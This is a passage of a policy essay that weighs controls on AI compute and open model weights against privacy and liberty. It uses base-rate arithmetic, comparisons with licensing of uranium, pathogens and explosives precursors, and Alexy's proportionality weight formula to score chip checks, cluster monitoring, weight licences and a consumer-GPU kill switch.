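### What screening everyone would find

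Suppose D nevertheless covered 100 million computers, and 100 of their owners were planning an attack. The monitor recognises 90 per cent of the planners and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of everyone else. One round of screening would flag

100 × 0.90 = 90 planners, and
99,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 100,000 innocent owners.

The chance that a flagged owner is dangerous is 90 in 100,090, or about 1 in 1,100. Planners are so rare that even a tiny error rate among everyone else produces far more false flags than true ones, though people who hear "99.9 per cent accurate" tend to assume that a flagged person is almost certainly guilty. If one investigator needed a day to clear each person, the work would occupy about 450 investigators for a year. Officials would also search the homes of some of the 100,000 people wrongly flagged.

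Repeating the test makes this worse. If officials screened every month and the errors fell at random, an innocent owner's chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be

1 − 0.999^12 ≈ 1.2 per cent,

which is about 1.2 million people.

Supporters can reply that police would not raid a house because of one alarm. If a second test were equally accurate and its mistakes were unrelated to the first test's, it would leave 81 of the planners and about 100 of the innocent owners, few enough for police to investigate carefully. But the mistakes would probably overlap, because a vaccine researcher or a professional security tester whose questions set off the first test would often set off the second as well. If the second test cleared only nine in ten of the innocent owners, 10,000 of them would remain.

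The 90 per cent figure is also generous, because the planners know about the monitor and the most careful would run their models on something without one.

Starting with a smaller group helps far more than improving the test. If police had 20,000 leads, perhaps from suppliers who had refused suspicious orders, and 50 of these people were planning an attack, the original test would flag 45 planners and only about 20 innocent people. The figures of 20,000 and 50 are invented for illustration.

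### Where milder measures act

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints. Controls on the weights have to apply before the developer publishes them. Other measures apply earlier, when a developer assembles the chips for training, or much later, when an attacker needs something besides a model.

| Measure | When it acts | What it leaves uncovered |
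|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Before the developer publishes | Foreign developers; abilities that testers miss or that fine-tuning adds later |
| Duties on developers, such as securing weights and releasing them in stages | During development and release | Developers abroad, and anyone who retrains a model already published |
| Limits on large clusters | Before training | Published models, and small models distilled from larger ones |
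| Screening of DNA orders | When someone buys materials | Hacking; suppliers that do not check; germs from other sources |
| Stronger cyber defence | Before and during an attack | Equipment that nobody updates; biological attacks |
| Liability | After the harm, though fear of it may act sooner | Attackers with no money or nothing to lose; harm too large for anyone to pay for |
| Ordinary criminal law | When police learn of a plan, or afterwards | Someone who works alone and tells nobody |

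None of these requires officials to look inside the bookkeeper's computer without a particular reason to suspect her. The rules on developers would still affect which models she could get. *Can open weight models ever be safe*, from the think tank CFG, proposes stricter conditions for more capable systems, with some weights perhaps open only to verified users for approved purposes. She might never qualify for those. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that rules penalising open weights would favour closed systems in the United States and leave other countries to lead in open ones. Requiring tests of every open model is mild for her but much harder on a small developer who has to pay for them.

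Narrower rules would restrict people less. In *Policy Approaches*, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, considered restricting particular models trained on biological data, which might make biological weapons harder to design without limiting general-purpose models. Just Security, a website on law and national security, similarly favours deciding how to release each model based on its risk, and expects export controls on open models to be porous.

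For biology, the best place for a check may be the company that sells the DNA, which can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences. Many suppliers already do this voluntarily, with uneven results. In a test that researchers at MIT made public in 2024, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped pieces of the 1918 influenza virus. The industry answered that the order had come from a legitimate biosecurity organisation, which may explain some of the shipments. A legislature could require these checks and test them regularly before it considered monitoring anyone's prompts, though the requirement would burden some scientists and suppliers.

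Hacking has no equivalent supplier, because an attacker needs only a computer and a connection. Defenders can shorten the time between a fix's release and its installation, when the Firefox attacks described earlier would work, but some machines never get updates. Milder measures are therefore weaker against hacking than against biological attacks. Monitoring home computers would not obviously make up for this weakness, since a security tester checking a client's network and a criminal attacking it may run the same program.

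Liability works best on companies. dri.es' *Responsibility follows control* argues that responsibility should rest with whoever has meaningful control at each stage, and not only with the developer who released the model. That would give a cloud company or a business that adapts a model a reason to be careful. It breaks down for the largest harms. American regulators value preventing one death at roughly $13 million, so a million deaths would come to

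1,000,000 × $13 million = $13 trillion,

which is more than any company is worth. A developer that can lose only what it owns has too little reason to guard against a loss of that size, so liability would need testing or compulsory insurance alongside it.

Criminal law already forbids making biological weapons and breaking into computers, and police can act on an attempt or a conspiracy before anyone is hurt. A judge can also approve a search of one suspect's machine. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea*, whose author works for a venture capital firm with AI investments, defends this approach and tells officials to focus on conduct, not code. It recommends prosecuting fraud and trade-secret theft, restricting some companies' access to chips, and letting the government refuse to buy particular models. Washington has mostly chosen measures of this kind. *Washington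 Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) described bans on government purchases and technical defences against copying, but no general ban, as of mid-October 2026.

These tools address a different danger. Prosecuting a Chinese company for copying an American model would not stop someone from using the copy to attack a water system. Opponents of strict controls often propose a milder measure without showing that it would reduce the same danger by as much. A milder rule that protects people less does not show that a strict one fails the necessity test.

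An imperfect control can still be very useful. Suppose 100 people are planning attacks, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is about 63 per cent. Stopping half of them would reduce it to about 40 per cent, and stopping 90 would reduce it to about 10 per cent. Tony Peng, an AI reporter whom MacCarthy quotes, overlooks this when he says that a US ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers because bad actors abroad would download the weights.

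Two imperfect measures can add up to a good one. If testing before release kept a useful model from half the planners, and DNA suppliers stopped 80 per cent of the rest, the number left would be

100 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 10,

the same number that the monitor in every computer missed. All these percentages are assumptions, and a planner clever enough to get round one barrier may get round both. The sum also applies only to biology. Against hackers the second barrier disappears and 50 remain, unless better defences stop them. A government defending D would need evidence that combinations like this fall short, and a critic of D should have to say which combination she has in mind.

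### Licences for uranium, germs and household chemicals

Governments already license dangerous things that private people might want to hold, so it is fair to ask why a computer should be different. In the United States, nobody may hold plutonium or enriched uranium without authorisation from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission or another federal body. This puts little burden on the public, because almost nobody has a use for these materials. Regulators also exempt harmless amounts of radioactive material, so the owner of a household smoke detector, which may contain less than a millionth of a gram of americium, needs no licence.

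Pathogens are a closer comparison with model weights, since anyone with one vial of bacteria can grow more. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with ties to white supremacists, ordered plague bacteria by post on the letterhead of a laboratory he had made up. Possessing plague was not a crime, so prosecutors charged him with fraud. Congress regulated transfers of dangerous pathogens the next year, and added strict rules on possession after someone posted anthrax spores to journalists and senators in 2001. Laboratories must now register and accept inspections, and the FBI checks each person with access. Only a few hundred organisations take part. The rules do less against insiders, and the FBI concluded that an Army scientist who had been allowed to work with anthrax had sent the spores.

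| What the government controls | How rare it is | How officials find it | Lawful everyday use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium and enriched uranium | A few large plants make it | Radiation detectors and strict accounts, though shielding can hide uranium | None at home |
| Dangerous pathogens | A few hundred registered American organisations | Registration, inspections and order checks | None at home |
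| Explosives ingredients | Common | Sellers check buyers and report odd purchases | Cleaning, gardening, hobbies |
| Graphics cards | Tens of millions sold a year | Sales records; their use looks like gaming | Games, design, photography, study |
| Open weights | Unlimited free copies | Host records for the first download only | Office work, programming, research |

The explosives rules come closest to a control on home computing. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019) bars members of the public from acquiring or possessing certain chemicals above a set concentration. The limit for nitric acid is 3 per cent, according to the European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2018)209* (2019). A country may license stronger mixtures up to a second limit, but the EU ended licensing for four chemicals, including sodium chlorate, because it found no legitimate public use for them. The ban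 does not cover farmers and other professionals who need the chemicals for their work.

An official deciding on a licence must consider the applicant's need, the alternatives, any criminal record and the storage arrangements. A licence lasts three years at most, and the applicant can appeal. The seller checks the buyer's identity and licence at every sale, keeps the record for 18 months, and reports a suspicious purchase within 24 hours. Warning signs include a buyer who cannot explain what the chemical is for or insists on paying a large sum in cash. The EU expressly exempted online marketplaces from a general duty to monitor, and the controls do not put monitoring devices in buyers' homes.

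A concentration limit works because weak acid still cleans things and is much less use for bombs. Computers have no such dividing line. The nearest thing might be memory, since most games run well on a card with 16 gigabytes and large AI models need more. But at three bits per weight, Muse Glimmer would take up

30 billion × 3 ÷ 8 = 11.25 billion bytes, or about 11 gigabytes,

at some cost in quality, so the smaller card could run it anyway. A limit would hurt film editors and researchers more than a patient attacker, who could join several cards together.

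A licence for weights could instead depend on what a model can do. Anyone could hold a model that tested below a set level of danger, but they would need permission for one above it. If the bookkeeper applied for a model above that level, citing her clients' confidentiality, an official might reply that a weaker model would do her accounts equally well. That would be a reasonable exchange, and she could appeal the decision. But the licence would be hard to enforce, because a friend could give her a copy of the weights without telling anyone, whereas a shop selling acid can count the bottles it hands over.

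The explosives rules are also a fair test of the claim that a control is useless if some people get around it. According to the 2019 text, the EU's earlier version had not "adequately prevented criminals" from getting the chemicals. The European Commission lists attacks with homemade explosives in Paris, Brussels, Manchester, Parsons Green and Lyon between 2015 and 2019, all while the earlier rules applied. The EU responded by tightening them. According to EUbusiness, it added sulphuric acid and ammonium nitrate to the restricted list and required a criminal background check before any licence. The Commission now says the regulation prevents terrorists from acquiring the ingredients, which is a stronger claim than its list of past attacks can support. To know how well the rules work, the Commission would have to count the plots that failed because somebody could not buy a chemical, and most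 of those never come to light.

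## Balancing liberty against catastrophic risk: four controls assessed

A control can reduce a danger better than any milder measure and still restrict liberty too much to be justified. The last stage of the proportionality test covers this problem, and it is unusually hard to apply when the danger is a possible catastrophe. If control D, the monitor or kill switch in every consumer graphics card, became law, the bookkeeper would certainly lose some privacy the day she bought her next card. Whoever judges the rule has to weigh that loss against a catastrophe that might never happen, with or without D.

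### Alexy's weight formula

*On Balancing and Subsumption* (2003), by the German legal philosopher Robert Alexy, breaks the comparison into steps. Alexy starts from a rule he finds in the decisions of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court: the more a measure harms one right, the more important its aim must be. Judges grade both the harm and the importance of the aim as light, moderate or serious. When tobacco companies objected to printing health warnings, the court treated the duty as a minor interference with their business and the health risks of smoking as great, so the companies lost easily. A total ban on tobacco products would have been a serious interference.

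Alexy's second rule covers doubtful facts. The more serious the interference, the more certain the facts behind it must be. He grades those facts as reliable, plausible or "not evidently false", which here means that nobody has ruled the danger out. To show how the grades combine, he gives light, moderate and serious the values 1, 2 and 4, and the three levels of certainty the values 1, 1/2 and 1/4:

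score = (seriousness of the interference × its certainty) ÷ (importance of the aim × its certainty)

A score above 1 means the measure is disproportionate, and a score below 1 means it is justified. At exactly 1, the harm and benefit are equal. *Limited Review in Balancing Fundamental Rights* explains that a measure does not fail in a tie, because under the usual test it fails only if the harm outweighs the benefit. The legislature may then choose whether to adopt it.

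The court's 1994 cannabis judgment illustrates the formula. The judges upheld Germany's ban although they found the evidence for it only "maintainable", which Alexy counts as 1/2. Even if the danger to public health was serious, the aim counted for at most 4 × 1/2 = 2, so the judges cannot have considered the ban more than a moderate interference with liberty. The same calculation limits control D. If D is a serious and certain interference, it counts as 4. The case for D can equal that only if the danger is serious and the evidence for it reliable, and can never exceed it.

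### Tiny probabilities and enormous losses

An economist would more likely multiply each loss by its probability, which gives its expected value. Suppose D lowered the yearly chance of a disaster that killed 1.2 billion people, Bostrom's threshold, by one in a million. On average it would save 1,200 lives a year. At the $13 million that American regulators put on preventing one death, shared among 100 million owners, that is worth

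1,200 × $13 million ÷ 100 million = $156 per owner per year.

D would be worth having if the average owner would accept a monitor for less than that amount. But if D lowered the chance by only one in 100 million, the threshold would be $1.56, and nobody could gather evidence that would distinguish the two estimates.

Larger losses make this worse. Someone who also counts 10 trillion people who might live in future if humanity survives could defend D because it lowered the chance of extinction by one in 10 billion, which would save 1,000 lives on average. Almost any rule would pass such a test. But a monitor in every computer might also raise the chance of a lasting tyranny by a similar amount, and nobody knows which change is larger.

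The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein looked for a rule between ignoring remote disasters and acting on every fear of them. The strong precautionary principle requires people who create a possible risk to prove that it is acceptable, even when nobody has shown that harm is likely. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) rejected it because every option carries some risk, so the principle forbids them all, including doing nothing. A ban on open weights, for instance, might stop an attacker but would also deny defenders the same models.

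Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, proposed a narrower version, under which it makes sense to take precautions against the worst case when an outcome could be catastrophic. He gave three reasons:

- People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of truly catastrophic losses.
- Politicians may delay without good reason when they must pay for precautions now and the benefits would come much later.
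- Risk, where people can estimate probabilities, differs from uncertainty, where they cannot.

All three apply to AI, and the second is a good reason to take modest precautions without waiting for proof. They support D less strongly. Maximin, a rule for choosing under uncertainty, picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome is a catastrophe with or without D, since a careful attacker could still use an old card, but with D there is also a monitor in everyone's computer. Maximin therefore counts against D unless D would reliably prevent the attack.

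Alexy's short scale counts no loss as more than 4, which prevents huge numbers from dominating the balancing but also makes the scale crude. Smoking and human extinction both count as 4, and a danger with one chance in a billion counts a quarter as much as a certain one if nobody can show that it is false.

### First scores

The following scores assume that each control would prevent a serious harm and that the loss of liberty is certain.

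| Control | Seriousness of the interference | Danger not ruled out (1/4) | Danger plausible (1/2) | Danger reliably shown (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: location checks on exported data-centre chips | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| B: declaring and monitoring holdings above 8 to 16 H100-equivalents | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| C: licence to share dangerous weights | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| C: licence to hold them | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
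| D: monitor or kill switch in every consumer card | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Control A interferes lightly because it falls on companies, does not reveal what a chip computes and cannot turn the chip off. B interferes moderately because, although it affects few people, an authority would learn what they compute and might have to visit a home to do so. Requiring a licence to share weights can delay or stop publication, though the developer may still describe the model and criticise the refusal. Requiring a licence to hold weights is worse because it controls what a person runs in private, and officials can enforce it only by searching. D subjects everyone to such searches without suspicion and can also take away the use of their computers.

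Critics could grade several of these controls differently. An exporter might call A moderate if the check relied on software that she could not inspect. Someone who expected B's limit to fall until it covered home cards would call B serious. A developer could also call the licence to share serious, because a refusal stops publication completely. By contrast, Yudkowsky and Soares think superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, so they would use the last column, where A and B pass easily and D still only ties.

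Supporters of D have better replies. Alexy's full formula also multiplies each side by the general weight of the right or aim, and he accepts that life weighs more than freedom of action. If life counted as 4 and privacy as 2, D's score against a danger not ruled out would fall from 4 to

(4 × 2 × 1) ÷ (4 × 4 × 1/4) = 2.

He also allows a finer scale of nine grades, running from 1 to 256 and doubling at each step, with lifelong imprisonment in the top grade. A monitor in a graphics card is surely less serious than that. If it belonged in the lowest of the three serious grades, worth 64, and human extinction in the highest, the score would be

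64 ÷ (256 × 1/4) = 1.

So D could tie on weak evidence and would win if the danger became plausible. This is a good argument against treating the short scale as precise, but it assumes that D would prevent the extinction.

### What each control would prevent

Alexy grades the importance of an aim by how badly the aim would suffer without the measure. A rule against a terrible danger therefore gets a high grade only if dropping the rule would make things much worse. Known gaps in a control should lower this grade. Doubt about whether the control would work at all belongs only under certainty, because counting it in both places would unfairly penalize the control.

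D would miss old cards and perhaps laptops but would still stop some careless people, so its importance is moderate at best. The top moderate grade on the nine-grade scale is worth 32, which brings D's score back up to 64 ÷ (32 × 1/4) = 8.

Requiring a licence to hold model weights would add little to requiring one to share them, because a rule on possession is so hard to enforce. The licence to share would mostly delay the spread of weights, so it is only moderately important. It could become more important if the main producers of open models, above all China and the United States, adopted the same rule.

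A does not touch home computers, and CSET's doubts about catching smugglers with signals alone make its importance moderate.

B is harder to grade because large clusters matter more than small ones. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments should keep the option of restraining AI even if they do not think restraint is justified today. It argues that once a catastrophically dangerous model exists, containing it would mean restricting the hardware that could run it, which is substantially harder than restricting training. People who care about privacy at home have a reason to take this seriously, because a government that monitored large clusters early might avoid a later demand for something like D. However, it would also have the beginnings of a monitoring system if that demand came.

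None of this supports a limit as low as eight chips, though supporters could argue that training is getting cheaper and that owners might combine several small clusters. Extending B from large clusters to small ones therefore deserves only a moderate grade.

### A surveillance power used on a school application

Many critics accept that A or B is mild but object to what officials might do with it later. Britain's Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, for example, gave public bodies rules for covert surveillance, and The Independent's *Council defends 'minimal' spying* describes its purpose as fighting crime and terrorism. In 2008 Poole Borough Council used the Act to find out whether a family lived close enough to a popular school.

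The facts come from the Investigatory Powers Tribunal's decision in *Paton v Poole Borough Council* (2010). Two callers had told the council that Jenny Paton was lying about her address. For three weeks an education officer checked two houses every day, sometimes watched from a parked car, and once followed Paton and her children along ten roads to a school. The official form named three children aged between 3 and 10 as targets and listed national security among its grounds. The council's head of legal services approved it. There was no evidence that anyone had first tried to interview the parents or visit the houses. Afterwards the council decided the family had been living in the right area and gave the child a school place.

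The tribunal held that the council had not acted to detect crime, that the surveillance was disproportionate, and that it had breached the family's right to private life. Local Government Lawyer's *Local authority loses school catchment surveillance case* reports that the council apologised and stopped using the power for school places. But UK Human Rights Blog's *Spying on school parents was unlawful and breach of human rights* (2010) warned that the ruling might not stop other councils, and the tribunal said that different facts could lead to a different result. Solicitors Journal's *Council slammed over use of surveillance powers* reports that authorities had also used the act against people suspected of dropping litter.

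Parliament later narrowed the power. Since November 2012 councils in England and Wales have needed a magistrate's approval for covert surveillance, and with a few exceptions they can use it only for offences punishable by six months or more in prison.

One case cannot establish how often powers spread to new uses, and Poole had used this one for school admissions only three times. But it shows how a power can spread without a new law. The act allowed surveillance to prevent "crime" or "disorder", both broad terms, and the council could authorise its own surveillance. The family found out only because the council told them.

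The formula can include this fear, because it allows for an interference that is uncertain. To turn A into D, Congress would have to pass new laws, so that outcome is not ruled out but has little evidence behind it. A serious interference at that level of certainty counts as

4 × 1/4 = 1,

which is no more than A's own light burden. If the change became plausible, it would count as 2, and A would score the same as B. For B the risk is already plausible, since an authority that monitors computing could pass what it learns to tax officials or the police unless the statute forbids it.

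### Safeguards, control by control

Sastry and colleagues propose five guardrails for governing computing power:

1. Leave out small-scale AI computing and chips that are not for AI.
2. Use methods that protect privacy, such as a check that reports only whether a computation followed the rules.
3. Control hardware in advance only where the harm would be too great for anyone to compensate afterwards.
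4. Review the thresholds and the list of controlled chips at least once a year.
5. Write limits into the law, including what information officials may request and from whom, with court review, protection for whistleblowers, internal inspectors and public reports.

The first guardrail gives individuals most of the protection. They estimate that data-centre AI chips made up only about 1 in 400,000 of the chips manufactured in 2022, so a rule confined to them would leave nearly every computer alone. It would also exempt the models that people run at home, and they want society to use the time gained through controls to build defences against those models. They also warn that home and data-centre hardware may become harder to separate, and that governments may then have to rely more on other tools.

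*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which favours hardware controls over closing access to models, also proposes protections against censorship and political repression. Several countries would have to agree before anyone could activate a constraint on a chip. A public log would record each use, and independent civil society groups would audit the system, which would end unless legislators renewed it.

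These safeguards work better for some controls than for others:

- **Court warrants** would help most under B, and in enforcing a ban on holding listed models. Poole shows the value of asking someone outside the agency. Under D a warrant restrains honest officials but does nothing about a thief who has the key.
- **Expiry dates** suit A and B, since inspectors can stop visiting. If the law behind D expired, the switch would still be in millions of cards.
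- **Independent oversight** could require a yearly count of who used the power and for what. It needs auditors who can examine the software inside a chip, which makes it hardest under D.
- **Compensation** could pay a laboratory for the cost of inspections or replace a chip that an official wrongly disabled. It cannot give back privacy.
- **Rising thresholds** would keep ordinary owners out of B as their hardware improves.

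A statute could tie B's limit to the fastest home card. If it chose 500 times that speed, the limit today would be

500 × 0.4 = 200 H100-equivalents,

or 25 servers that cost over $5 million together. If home cards became twice as fast, the limit would rise to 400. An owner just below 200 would need between 32 and 53 years for a training run of 10^26 FLOP, but only four to six months for one of 10^24, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. Whether 200 is too high therefore depends on how much training a dangerous model needs, and the answer will change as methods improve. A rising limit accepts that risk in order to keep inspectors out of people's homes.

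The next table scores each control, assuming its best safeguards are in place. The importance grade reflects what the control would prevent. The certainty grade applies to the danger the control best addresses, which is chip smuggling for A, a runaway system trained on a large cluster for B, and serious criminal attacks for C and D.

| Control with safeguards | Interference | Importance | Certainty | Score |
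|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, with a choice of audit or signal and no power to disable chips | 1 | 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| B above 200 H100-equivalents, with hearings and an expiry date | 1 | 4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| Extending B down to 8 to 16 | 2 | 2 | 1/4 | 4 |
| C: licence to publish, with deadlines and a judge | 2 | 2 | 1/2 | 2 |
| C: offence of knowingly holding a listed model, with warrants | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 4 |
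| D, with warrants | 4 | 2 | 1/2 | 4 |

Control A and the high-threshold version of control B end in ties, so a legislature could reasonably adopt or reject either. Both ties depend on the safeguards. For example, if an authority could share what it learned under B with the police, the interference would be at least moderate and the score would be 2.

The licence to publish fails narrowly, and would tie if other countries joined, but this result assumes that officials must prove the danger. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that governments should allow the release of the most advanced models only once they can assure the public that the models are aligned and safe, because reacting afterwards may be too late. A developer could wait indefinitely for such an assurance, so the interference would be serious and the score would double to 4.

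D's supporters would have to win two arguments to reach a tie. They would need to show that the monitor stayed dormant in a way owners could check for themselves, which might reduce the interference to moderate and the score to 2. They would also need to show that D stopped most attackers, which would raise its importance to serious:

2 ÷ (4 × 1/2) = 1.

They would then have to meet the necessity test separately.

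### The objection that rights should not be weighed

Some philosophers think balancing is a mistake. Jürgen Habermas argued that no rational standards for weighing exist, so judges do it "either arbitrarily or unreflectively". Alexy discusses two of his objections in *Constitutional Rights, Balancing, and Rationality*. One is that balancing is irrational and deprives rights of their force, since a right that gives way whenever something else seems important enough protects nobody. The other is that it replaces the question of what is correct with a question of degree. Peixoto, in *Robert Alexy’s balancing*, emphasises how much the judge decides, including which principles to weigh and how important each one is.

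Alexy replies that judges have to give reasons for their grades and that other people can criticise those reasons, so the grades are not arbitrary even if someone disagrees with them. His example is a case about *Titanic*, a German satirical magazine that had called a paraplegic army officer a "born Murderer" and later a "cripple". A lower court awarded him 12,000 marks in damages, which the Constitutional Court regarded as a serious interference with free expression. It found the first phrase a moderate or minor harm, because the magazine gave many people joke names of that kind, and the second a serious humiliation, so damages could stand only for the second.

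He also thinks that balancing protects rights more strongly as the interference gets worse. When a measure attacks a person's dignity, hardly any reason can justify it. The European rule that no aim can override the essence of a right has a similar effect, but by different reasoning.

The numbers are easier to criticize than the method. *On Apples and Oranges*, a comment on an article by the legal scholar Niels Petersen, discusses whether Alexy's three grades measure things or only rank them. If they only rank, dividing one by another proves little. If the grades were 1, 2 and 3 instead of 1, 2 and 4, A's first score against a danger not ruled out would be 1 ÷ (3 × 1/4), or about 1.3, and A would fail instead of tying. D's score would still be 4. Alexy says the numbers only illustrate judgments, so a tie is a sign that the answer depends on small choices, while a score of 4 is harder to dispute.

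Refusing to weigh rights against risk does not settle every case either. People who run hospitals have rights to life and safety, and a government that never restricted anyone's computing would be choosing one set of rights over another without explaining why. A defender of absolute rights can answer that the government must not violate rights itself, even to stop other people from doing worse. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick held a similar view, but in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) he left open whether rights could give way to avert a "catastrophic moral horror". Anyone who shares his view and opposes D still has to decide whether they would oppose it if the evidence of such a horror became reliable.
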